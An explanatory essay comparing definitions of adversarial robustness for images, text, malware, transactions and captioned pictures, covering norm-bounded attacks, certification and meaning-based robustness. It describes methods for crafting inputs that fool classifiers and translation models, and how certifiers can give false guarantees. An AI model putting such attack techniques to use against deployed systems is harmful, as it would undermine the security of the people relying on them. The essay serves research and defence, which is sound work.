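# Defining adversarial robustness for text, multimodal and non-perceptual inputs

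## The standard definition and the inputs it was made for

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone designs inputs to make it fail. Research on it developed around image recognition, and most of its vocabulary still comes from there. In the standard image example, a change too slight to see makes the model give a different answer. Developers now want the same property in models that process messages, scan program files, screen bank payments or assess pictures with captions. For those inputs, it is much less obvious what counts as a slight change, or why it should matter that a change is slight.

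The models in question are mostly classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph and "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The model receives a photograph as a long row of numbers, one brightness value for each colour of each pixel. Developers fit the rule that links those numbers to labels using a large collection of labelled examples, rather than writing it by hand. A moderation classifier, which decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules, works the same way.

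An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, with a narrower meaning. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier output l, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They could not compute the smallest change exactly, but an optimisation routine found good approximations for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the period, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich", and the alterations were hard to see even side by side with the originals.

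Random noise had a much weaker effect. The network misclassified every handwritten digit with the designed changes, but it still got half the digits right under noise about sixteen times as strong, which made them hardly readable. Szegedy and colleagues counted the network's answers to the designed changes as errors because a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". This seems obvious for photographs, and the standard definition depends on it.

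### Measuring the size of a change

To say that a change is small, one needs a way to measure it. Write the starting input as x, the altered input as x', and the difference between them as δ = x' − x, a list of d numbers. Two measures, both from a family that mathematicians call ℓp norms, dominate the research:

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).
- The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single number, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

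A strip of three grey pixels has brightness 120, 64 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. Models generally receive these values divided by 255, so a limit of ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) in the ℓ∞ norm lets an attacker change each pixel by up to eight steps. The strip 128, 56, 200 is within the limit, but 120, 64, 209 is outside it because its last pixel has changed by nine. Under the ℓ2 norm, however, the second strip is closer to the original, at a distance of 9/255 (about 0.035) compared with √(8² + 8²)/255 (about 0.044) for the first. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, call the choice of norm and the choice of ε both "somewhat arbitrary".

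With the ruler and the limit fixed, the definition is short. In the form that Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give it, a classifier f is ε-locally robust at x if

f(x') = f(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε.

The word "every" makes the definition demanding. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, is 3,072 numbers. If each number can change by up to 8/255, it can take 17 values (fewer near black or white), so the definition covers roughly 17 to the power of 3,072 images around each original.

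The ℓ∞ norm owes much of its popularity to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which gave two reasons for using it. The first is that digital images often store brightness in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than that, however many pixels they affect. The second is that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every number by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of weights. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the total moves by about 0.96, although each input contributes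 only about 0.0003 on average. The paper argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple model to be vulnerable to the same attack. Its example became the field's best-known picture, a panda that Google's image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after a change of ε = 0.007 to each input value.

The argument from camera precision justifies ignoring only changes smaller than one step. The usual test limit on CIFAR-10 is eight steps, so anyone who uses it has to argue instead that people do not notice the changes.

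### Robust accuracy

Local robustness concerns one input. To score a whole model, researchers report its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly and would still label correctly under any allowed change. Nobody can try every allowed change, so researchers estimate this share by running an attack. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the image a little in the direction that most increases the model's error, then brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Mangal and colleagues point out, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

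The main method for raising the score is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it and fit it to the altered images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave this the form that most later work adopted, in which developers choose the model's parameters to minimise its average loss (a numerical measure of error) on the worst allowed version of each training image. The paper's CIFAR-10 model reached 46% robust accuracy against its strongest attack. Results have improved since then, but slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the results of 98 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, all tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On average, the models labelled 87.49% of unaltered images correctly and 53.44% under attack. The most robust model scored 93.6% and 75.28%, while the best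 undefended classifier labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. After a decade of work on a small, simple version of the problem, the best defended model is still wrong, or can be made wrong, on a quarter of the images.

### Three jobs for one inequality

The condition ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε serves three purposes. It approximates human perception, on the assumption that people cannot see a change below the limit. It guarantees that the correct label is unchanged, so any new answer from the model must be a mistake. It also limits the attacker, who could otherwise replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon and count the new answer as a successful attack.

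Authors rarely distinguish between using the set of allowed changes to limit the attacker, to limit what a viewer can see, and to guarantee that the label stays the same. Mądry and colleagues write that the set "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary", and in the next sentence that for images they choose it to capture perceptual similarity. But the changes an attacker can make need not be imperceptible to a viewer. Authors usually leave the guarantee about labels unstated, though Mangal and colleagues explicitly assume, in their theorem linking robustness to accuracy under attack, that the true label stays constant throughout the region around each input.

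For photographs the three jobs fit together fairly well, which is why the definition caught on, but the fit is loose. First, a norm is an imperfect measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images it is a large change in any ℓp norm. Conversely, people can sometimes see changes of only 8/255. In an experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew to look for alterations flagged 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used an image at 8/255 as the sample of a "highly perturbed" one in the instructions for a similar experiment. Göpfert and colleagues give a reason to expect no clean threshold: whether a person notices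 a change depends on the image, and a norm does not account for that.

The guarantee that the label stays the same also sometimes fails. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that its best model got wrong under attack at 8/255. Three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. For 727 of them, the original label no longer fitted. Either no clear object remained or, in 39% of those cases, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the model. The three people were members of the research team, so the exact share is approximate. Still, on about 7% of the test set, a model is marked wrong unless it gives an answer that people looking at the same image would not give. These images lack what researchers call validity, which means that an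 altered input keeps the label, meaning or function that the definition requires it to keep.

For inputs other than photographs, the size of a change doesn't indicate whether it preserves meaning, whether a person will notice it, or whether an attacker can make it. Adding two letters to "This medicine is safe for children" turns "safe" into "unsafe" and reverses the meaning. "Kids can take this drug without worry" differs from the original in nearly every character but means much the same. Readers can see any change to a sentence, apart from tricks with look-alike letters, so invisibility can't separate harmless edits from harmful ones. The person writing the message can also choose either version just as easily.

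A program file usually has no viewer, and whether it is malicious depends on what it does when it runs. Changing one byte may stop it running, which makes it harmless, while appending a megabyte of unused data does not change its behaviour. Gilmer and colleagues observe that malware authors have a vast choice of code changes that preserve what the program does. Their changes must preserve the payload, which is whatever has to survive for the attack to be worth making, in this case working code.

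A bank transaction combines different kinds of data, such as an amount, a time, a merchant and a country. Any single distance between transactions has to convert between euros and hours at an arbitrary rate. If a bank must report every cash deposit of €10,000 or more, adding one euro to a deposit of €9,999 changes the correct classification, but moving the deposit from Tuesday to Friday does not. A ball of radius ε also doesn't describe the limits on a launderer, who can choose the amount and the day but cannot make a new account ten years old, and may lose money on each failed attempt.

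Captioned pictures add the problem that their meaning depends on the image and the caption together. A photograph of a pigsty captioned "our holiday cottage" is a joke about a bad booking. Changing the caption to "where the new neighbours belong" makes it an insult, though the distance between the two photographs is zero. Moving that second caption into the image itself visibly changes many pixels but leaves the insult the same.

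### A template for the alternatives

A definition that covers these cases has to state separately what the norm settles all at once. Let the allowed set A(x) be all the inputs that an attacker is able to submit, having begun from x. Let the reference judgement o(x') be the answer that counts as correct for x', whether it comes from a person, a rule or an idealised oracle. Then an attack on a classifier f succeeds if

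x' is in A(x), and f(x') ≠ o(x').

If the attacker creates the input from scratch, as a spammer may, there is no x and the allowed set is A. The norm-bounded definition is the special case where A(x) contains every x' within ε of x and o(x') is assumed to equal o(x).

The choice of o(x') in that formula matters. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers compare the model's new answer f(x') with one of three things: its earlier answer f(x), the original input's correct label o(x), or the changed input's correct label o(x'). Local robustness uses f(x) and robust accuracy uses o(x). All three comparisons agree if the model was right about x and the change doesn't alter the correct label. Otherwise they can disagree. Suppose a loan is approved only if two boxes are ticked, and a classifier has learned this rule perfectly. If one box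 on an approved application is then unticked, the classifier correctly changes its answer. Comparing that answer with f(x) or o(x) makes this a successful attack even though the classifier never errs, whereas comparing it with o(x') shows that the answer is correct.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes a practical drawback, which is that o(x') is usually impossible to measure because altered inputs do not come with labels. Robust accuracy uses the starting input's label instead, which is only as reliable as the assumption that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. A definition that drops the norm needs another way to determine the correct label.

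The four main views on how to fill in the template differ over what belongs in the allowed set, A(x), and who judges. On the small-change view, A(x) contains only alterations of a fixed, measurable size, and all of them keep the starting label. This makes it possible to certify a system, that is, to prove mathematically that no allowed input changes its output. On the meaning view, A(x) contains every alteration, however large, that people judge to leave the meaning intact. On the intended-function view, A(x) contains any input the system ought to handle, and whether an output is right depends on what the system is for. On the attacker view, which goes back to early research on spam filters, A(x) contains whatever a particular adversary has the ability and resources to produce, and an output is wrong when it gives the adversary what they wanted.

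## The case for small, measurable changes

Mangal and colleagues, who wrote the fullest recent defence of the norm-bounded definition, argue that a model has to pass this test before it can pass a harder one, and that a fixed measure of change makes it possible to prove the result. Defenders of the definition do not claim that it covers everything an attacker might do. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that it is both too weak, because real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong, because many attackers lack the control over every pixel that it assumes.

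### A test that any robust model should pass

Suppose an attacker can crop, rotate and recolour a photograph, and can also change each pixel slightly. The allowed set A(x) then contains the ball of radius ε around x, so a model that fails anywhere in the ball is not robust to this attacker. Being right throughout the ball is not enough to show robustness, because the model may still fail when the photograph is cropped, rotated or recoloured. Göpfert and colleagues likewise treat robustness in a norm as a starting point for measuring how closely a model matches human perception.

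The argument works only if the ball lies inside A(x). This is true for someone who uploads image files to a website, but not for a malware author, because many small changes to a program's bytes stop it running. A malware detector could fail the norm-bounded test and still catch every working program a criminal could produce, so the test is not a minimum requirement for program files.

The method extends beyond pixel changes. Rotating a picture by five degrees is a large change in any ℓp norm, but a single number, the angle, describes it. Researchers can let A(x) be all rotations of x up to some angle and limit the angle just as they would limit δ. Mangal and colleagues cite work that does this for rotations and other transformations that a matrix can describe. A bank could similarly let A(x) include versions of a payment that a launderer has delayed by up to some number of days. But someone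 has to list the transformations in advance and have a number that measures each one, and there is no obvious number for paraphrasing a sentence.

### Why similarity of meaning is hard to certify

Proving robustness to every change that preserves meaning, rather than only to small, measurable changes, would require a precise definition of similar meaning. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can specify one in a form that a proof could use, even for two images. A second neural network could judge whether x' still means the same as x, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as that network, and an attacker might fool both networks at once.

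Experiments with learned measures of similarity support this worry. The best known, LPIPS, compares two images by the internal values they produce in a neural network, and it correlates well with human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used LPIPS instead of a norm to limit the attacker. But *E-LPIPS* (2019) had already constructed pairs of images that look dissimilar to people but are close under LPIPS. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes often reverse which of two images is closer to a third under such a measure.

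Building an ideal distance is also as hard as building a perfect classifier. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) considers such a distance, under which any picture of a cat is closer to every other picture of a cat than to anything that is not a cat, and likewise for every other class. With this distance, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

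This result supports Mangal and colleagues' argument against using a learned model to judge meaning, but it also applies to norms. A norm is a simple formula that nobody expects to classify images, but it has the advantage that an attacker cannot fool it.

### What a certificate proves

A certifier checks whether any change of size up to ε to a given input would alter a model's answer. A sound certifier never passes an input for which such a change exists, but it may reject inputs that are robust. Avoiding both kinds of error is NP-complete for standard networks, so no fast general method is known, and practical certifiers err on the side of rejection.

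One leading approach limits how fast a model's scores can change. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The Lipschitz constant L of the scores is the most by which they can move, per unit of change in the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting guarantee, which for the ℓ2 norm is that the answer cannot change within a radius

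r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

With L = 1 and top two scores of 2.0 and 1.3, r is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. The gap is divided by √2 because one change can lower the highest score and raise the second-highest at the same time.

A large lead guarantees little robustness unless L is known and small. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

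The main rival approach, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. It works with almost any model, but it needs many runs and its guarantee holds only with high probability. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes these two approaches as the current leaders for ℓ2 changes.

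Verified robust accuracy, or VRA, is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly and the certifier passes. Mangal and colleagues prove that it is a lower bound on accuracy under attack:

VRA(f, D) ≤ Acc(f, D′)

Here D is the distribution that unaltered inputs come from, and D′ is any distribution that an attacker can produce by changing each of them by at most ε. The theorem has two assumptions:

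- **Separation:** any two unaltered inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart.
- **Stable labels:** no change of up to ε alters the correct label of an unaltered input.

If the certifier passes an input, no allowed change alters the model's answer. By the stable-labels assumption, no allowed change alters the correct answer either. So if the model is right about the original input, it is still right after any allowed change. Without separation, one altered image could lie within ε of both a cat image and a dog image and would need both labels.

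Suppose a model labels eight of ten test photographs correctly. The certifier certifies six of those eight, and also one of the two that the model gets wrong. The VRA is 6/10, or 60%, which excludes the certified wrong answer because its certificate guarantees only that the model stays wrong. No attacker limited to ε can make the model wrong on the six certified correct answers. If someone attacks the other two correctly labelled photographs and succeeds on one, the measured robust accuracy is 70%. The true figure is either 60% or 70%, depending on whether a better attack would succeed on the remaining photograph.

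The theorem is about the whole distribution, and ten photographs are also a small sample of it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a score of 60% on ten images shows with 95% confidence only that the VRA is at least 21%. With 10,000 images, the lower bound would be only about 1.2 percentage points below the score.

A deployed system can also run the certifier on every input and decline to answer when certification fails. Mangal and colleagues prove that any answer the system gives is the one it would have given to the unaltered input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that adversarial examples can receive certificates too. Both claims are true, because the proof assumes that the attacker stayed within ε. An attacker who changes a picture by more than ε, moving it well into the region that the model labels "ostrich", may obtain a certificate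 for "ostrich", and the system has no original to compare it with. Even a classifier that gives the same answer to everything receives a certificate for every input. Cullen and colleagues worry that users who hear "guaranteed" will neglect other precautions, a likely result they call "security theater".

### When the correct label changes inside the ball

The stable-labels assumption is harder to defend, because norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to people. If a picture has black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel makes the largest possible ℓ∞ change, yet a viewer sees the same stripes.

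Changes of equal size can also have very different effects on the content. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of ℓ2 size 19 to a photograph of a goldfinch. One adds imperceptible random noise, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. A model robust to every change of that size must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered input whose correct label has changed although the model's answer has not. In symbols, o(x') ≠ o(x) but f(x') = f(x), with x' within ε of x. Under the standard definition, the model's unchanged answer counts as a success.

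Their experiment used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because in 2020 it was the only image task on which models were robust to large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test digit to look more like that image, while staying within the limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

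With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, meaning each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the researcher on 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% and the researcher on 26%. There was almost no disagreement about the unaltered digits.

The researchers then tested a model with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at the 0.4 limit. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof behind the 87% correctly guaranteed that the model's answers would not change, but for many of these images the right label had changed.

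Training models to be more robust made the problem worse. On the digits that the program had successfully changed within the 0.3 limit, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a model adversarially trained for that limit never agreed with them. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but models trained for large limits still did worse than the undefended one.

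A limit smaller than 0.4 helps but doesn't remove the problem. A limit of 0.4 is arguably too large, since it allows changes of 102 brightness steps out of 255, while the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is eight. But even at eight steps, Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images that no longer fitted their label.

The experiment also shows why separation is weak evidence for stable labels. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that standard datasets are well separated, and argue that this makes stable labels feasible. But separation describes only the collected images. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the collection may contain nothing halfway between a 3 and a 5, even though such an image is easy to draw with an image editor. Developers can check separation by measuring distances, but they have to show altered images to people to check that labels are stable.

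### How much certificates cover in 2026

Certified accuracy has risen quickly. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with L = 1 and up to two billion parameters, far larger than most earlier ones. Their best results are below. ImageNet is the larger and harder collection of photographs, and all limits are in the ℓ2 norm.

| Test collection | Limit ε | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
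|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best earlier Lipschitz model in their comparison reached 14.2% on ImageNet at ε = 1. Training the network for the larger limit lowers its accuracy on ordinary images from 57% to 41%. Mangal and colleagues argue that this trade-off is not inevitable when the data are separated, because a function that is accurate, robust and easy to certify must exist. Nobody has yet trained a network that comes close to such a function on ImageNet.

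The 81.7% is not directly comparable with the 75.28% that the most robust CIFAR-10 model scores under attack, because the two figures concern very different amounts of change. An ℓ2 limit of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values in the image by about 0.65 of a step each. A limit of 108/255 allows about two steps each. The attack benchmark allows up to eight steps for every value. Cullen and colleagues note more generally that a certificate in one norm may give much weaker protection against an attacker who works in another.

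This creates a dilemma for the small-change view. Labels are probably stable under changes small enough for researchers to certify well, but a guarantee limited to those changes rules out very little. Changes large enough to matter to an attacker begin to alter the labels.

Certification is also least developed for the models now most widely used. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with certificates of comparable size. The transformer's central operation, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and modified versions that do have one have mostly been used to stabilise training. Separately, it is hard to say what counts as an attack on a language model.

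For other text classifiers, researchers have produced certificates that count edits instead of measuring a norm. These certificates also have the problem that a small change can alter the correct label, and the problem is severe because adding two letters turns "safe" into "unsafe". If a certificate covered that edit, the classifier would have to give both claims the same label.

Software that implements a correct theorem can still give false guarantees. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one well-known certifier that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images, although adversarial examples existed within the certified distance.

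### A research problem or a threat model

Another argument for studying small changes does not depend on whether attackers would use them. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives two reasons to care about adversarial examples. They may describe what an attacker would really do, or they may be a failure that researchers cannot yet explain or fix. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues for the second reason in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, using a well-known picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. He says the example is "not a real threat" but points to something fundamental about how easily machine-learning models fail.

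Searching for worst cases is valuable partly because it can find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the worst case reveals something about the network itself, independent of any particular attack's strengths.

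Small changes also help show what a model has learned. Mangal and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a cat "dog" because the picture contains a tennis ball. The classifier has learned a real pattern in its training data, but the wrong one for the task. When a meaningless change alters a model's answer, that is evidence of the same kind of fault, whether or not anyone would exploit it.

More computing power has not solved the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best CIFAR-10 model, which reached about 74% robust accuracy. According to Brau and colleagues, the trend in that work implies that reaching its ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

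This is a good reason to keep studying small changes, even if real attackers do not limit themselves to them. The test images must still be valid, because a model has not failed if it changes its answer when the correct label changes. This reason also limits what the results can show. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that testing a spam detector against people who cannot see inside it is very different from finding the worst case for a self-driving car's vision. A score for small changes is evidence about the spam detector's security only if that robustness carries over to the changes spammers actually make.

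## The case for defining robustness by meaning

A spam filter that withstands small edits may still fail when a spammer rewrites the whole message. When robustness is defined by meaning, a model is robust only if it still answers correctly after any alteration that preserves the input's meaning or changes it in a known way, however different the altered input looks.

### Words as points in space

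La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, make the most detailed argument for defining text robustness by meaning. They begin with how researchers had adapted the image definition to text. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and words used in similar contexts tend to get similar numbers. Embeddings give text something like pixel values, so one can draw a ball of radius ε around a sentence and check whether the model gives the same answer everywhere inside it. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska call this local continuous robustness.

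A vocabulary is finite, but the ball contains infinitely many points. Almost none of them is the embedding of a word, so nobody can type them. Suppose an embedding is a single number, with "good" at 0.50, "nice" at 0.53 and "bad" at 0.59. A ball of radius 0.07 around "good" runs from 0.43 to 0.57 and contains only "good" and "nice". If the model gives a wrong answer at 0.56, it fails the test, although no sentence could produce that value.

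The obvious fix is to check only the points that correspond to words, which La Malfa and Kwiatkowska call local discrete robustness. The model in the example passes this test if it treats "good" and "nice" alike. Any model that passes the continuous test also passes the discrete one, but the reverse is not always true.

The discrete test still relies on closeness in the embedding, which is a poor guide to meaning. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and often end up near each other. If the radius in the example grows to 0.10, the ball includes "bad", and a model that judges film reviews must give "the movie was bad" the same label as "the movie was good" to count as robust. The test also allows only word-for-word swaps, so it can cover "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion in fewer words.

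### An oracle and a set of rules

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska replace the ball with an oracle and a linguistic rule. The oracle is an imaginary judge that labels every text correctly and rejects any text that does not belong to the task. If the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, the oracle rejects a recipe. A linguistic rule R takes a text s and produces a set S' of new texts, all of which the oracle accepts. The rule can add, remove or replace words, and can reverse the correct label as long as the new label is known. One of their rules, shallow negation, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good".

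Let p be the model's ordinary accuracy on the task, p' its accuracy on the new texts, and τ a small tolerance. The model is τ-semantically robust for the rule R and the text s if

average of p' over S' ≥ p − τ.

Suppose a model labels 90% of ordinary reviews correctly, the tolerance is 0.05, and the rule produces 20 negated versions of "the movie was good". To pass, the model must label at least 85% of them correctly, which is 17 out of 20. A model that ignores the word "not" might call all 20 positive. It would score zero here, but it would get a perfect score on a test that only checked whether its answers matched its answer to the original sentence.

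Unlike the norm-bounded definition, this definition can therefore handle an alteration that ought to change the answer. It compares f(x') with o(x') rather than with o(x).

However, τ-semantic robustness is also weaker than it looks, because it takes an average. The model that got 17 of the 20 sentences right passes, but an attacker who can choose among the 20 will send one of the other three. Norm-bounded robustness allows no such exceptions. A stricter version of the meaning view would keep the oracle and the rules but require the model to be right on every text in S'. τ-semantic robustness measures how well a model copes with a kind of language, which matters for security but isn't enough to establish it.

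### Testing models on negation and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested models on shallow negation, mixed sentiment (a good actor in a bad film) and sarcasm. They generated the test sentences from templates with gaps for words such as "thriller", "boring" and "very", and fixed the correct label of each template in advance. They trained four kinds of small neural network, each with about 40,000 parameters, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of labelled film reviews. They trained 20 copies of each kind and averaged their results. They also tested BERT, a much larger language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text.

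All of these models labelled about 90% of ordinary test reviews correctly. The small networks did badly on the templates, where guessing would score about 50%. The table gives results for the two better kinds of small network, before and after extra training on examples of the relevant phenomenon, and for BERT without that extra training.

| Accuracy on templates | LSTM network | Self-attention network | BERT |
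|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow negation | 48% → 64% | 48% → 60% | 79% |
| Mixed sentiment | 51% → 64% | 55% → 56% | 70% |
| Sarcasm | 56% → 48% | 52% → 62% | 85% |

The two simpler kinds of network scored about 40% on negation and barely improved with the extra examples. The gains in the table were also sensitive to how many times the researchers repeated the extra examples in the training data. The gains appeared at 750 repetitions but not at 500, and the results got worse again at 1,000.

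These scores come from old models and don't measure how well current ones understand negation. They do show that a model can have high accuracy on ordinary test data and still fail almost completely on a common feature of language.

In a separate experiment, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether robustness in the older sense helps. They trained the two simpler kinds of network with interval bound propagation, a method for making a model provably stable inside a small ball. On negation, one kind stayed at around 40% accuracy, and the other rose from 38% to 50% at best, which is no better than guessing. On mixed sentiment, the first kind fell from 47% to below 30%. They conclude that classical robustness is linguistically brittle. The result is weaker evidence than that phrase suggests, because the larger of their two radii was 0.01 in a space about 3.17 across. A ball that small around a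 word may contain no other word, so the training may not have taught the networks anything about synonyms or negation.

Whether a model counts as robust also depends on the test sentences. BERT scored 79% on the negation templates but 86% on negated sentences that other researchers had collected from real texts. With a tolerance of 0.05 and an ordinary accuracy of 90%, it fails on the first set and passes on the second. Some of the templates also have debatable labels. One produces sentences such as "This thriller movie is not extremely bad" and labels them positive, though most people would not read them that way, so a model that answers "negative" is marked wrong, perhaps unfairly.

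### Weighing what goes in against what comes out

An attack can make a translation slightly worse or turn it into nonsense, whereas a classifier's answer either changes or doesn't. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed that an adversarial example for a model that turns one text into another should preserve the meaning of the source text and destroy the meaning of the output. If someone changes "he's very friendly" to "he's very adversarial", the translation should change too, and a test based only on the output would count a correct translation as damage.

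They measure both sides on a scale from 0 to 1. Let s_src be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences. Let s_before be the similarity between a correct reference translation and the model's translation of the original, and s_after the same figure for its translation of the altered sentence. The relative damage to the output is

d_tgt = (s_before − s_after) / s_before,

or zero if the translation did not get worse. The attack succeeds if

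s_src + d_tgt > 1.

This is equivalent to d_tgt > 1 − s_src, so the output must lose more meaning than the input did.

One of their examples is the French sentence "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", about people who reinvest their money in more lawsuits. The attack swapped or repeated letters in three words, giving "Ilss", "dierctement" and "engagaent". A French reader can still follow the sentence, but the model's translation shrank from a clumsy full sentence to "de plus." The source similarity was 0.81 and the damage was 0.84, for a total of 1.65, so the attack clearly succeeded.

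Michel and colleagues computed these scores automatically with chrF, which counts the short runs of letters that two sentences share. They chose it by comparing three automatic measures with human ratings. People rated the similarity of 900 pairs of French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English ones from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, well written). chrF correlated best with these ratings, but the correlation was only 0.59 in French and 0.50 in English.

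Another of their examples shows what a correlation of that size can mean in practice. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation went from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The translation lost the month, yet the measure recorded no damage. It also gave the two French sentences a similarity of only 0.54, although most readers would understand both.

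Including the source side changes which attack looks best, even with a crude measure. The table compares three ways of replacing three words per sentence in attacks on one French-to-English model.

| How the attack chooses replacements | Source similarity | Damage to output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Words with nearby embeddings | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

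An attack that can use any word does the most damage, but largely because it changes what the sentence says. Swapping letters was the only method that consistently scored above 1 across the models and languages tested.

The distinction also matters for defence. When the researchers trained a French-to-English model only on sentences altered with arbitrary words, its score on ordinary text fell from 55.7 to 53.4 on a 100-point scale, and it became slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps. Training on sentences with swapped letters left that score almost unchanged, at 55.6, and cut the damage from letter swaps by a third. This is probably because arbitrary replacements often teach the model to produce a translation that no longer fits the sentence.

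### Images without a size limit

The same argument applies to pictures. Someone who wants to fool a self-driving car could put stickers on a stop sign, but could also manufacture a new sign with a different typeface and size. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, use this case to argue that any input can be a threat if it fools the classifier without confusing people. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x that the oracle can label and for which

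f(x) ≠ o(x).

This definition uses no starting image, distance or ε. As in La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's definition, the oracle has a limited domain, so an image that people cannot recognise doesn't count as an adversarial example.

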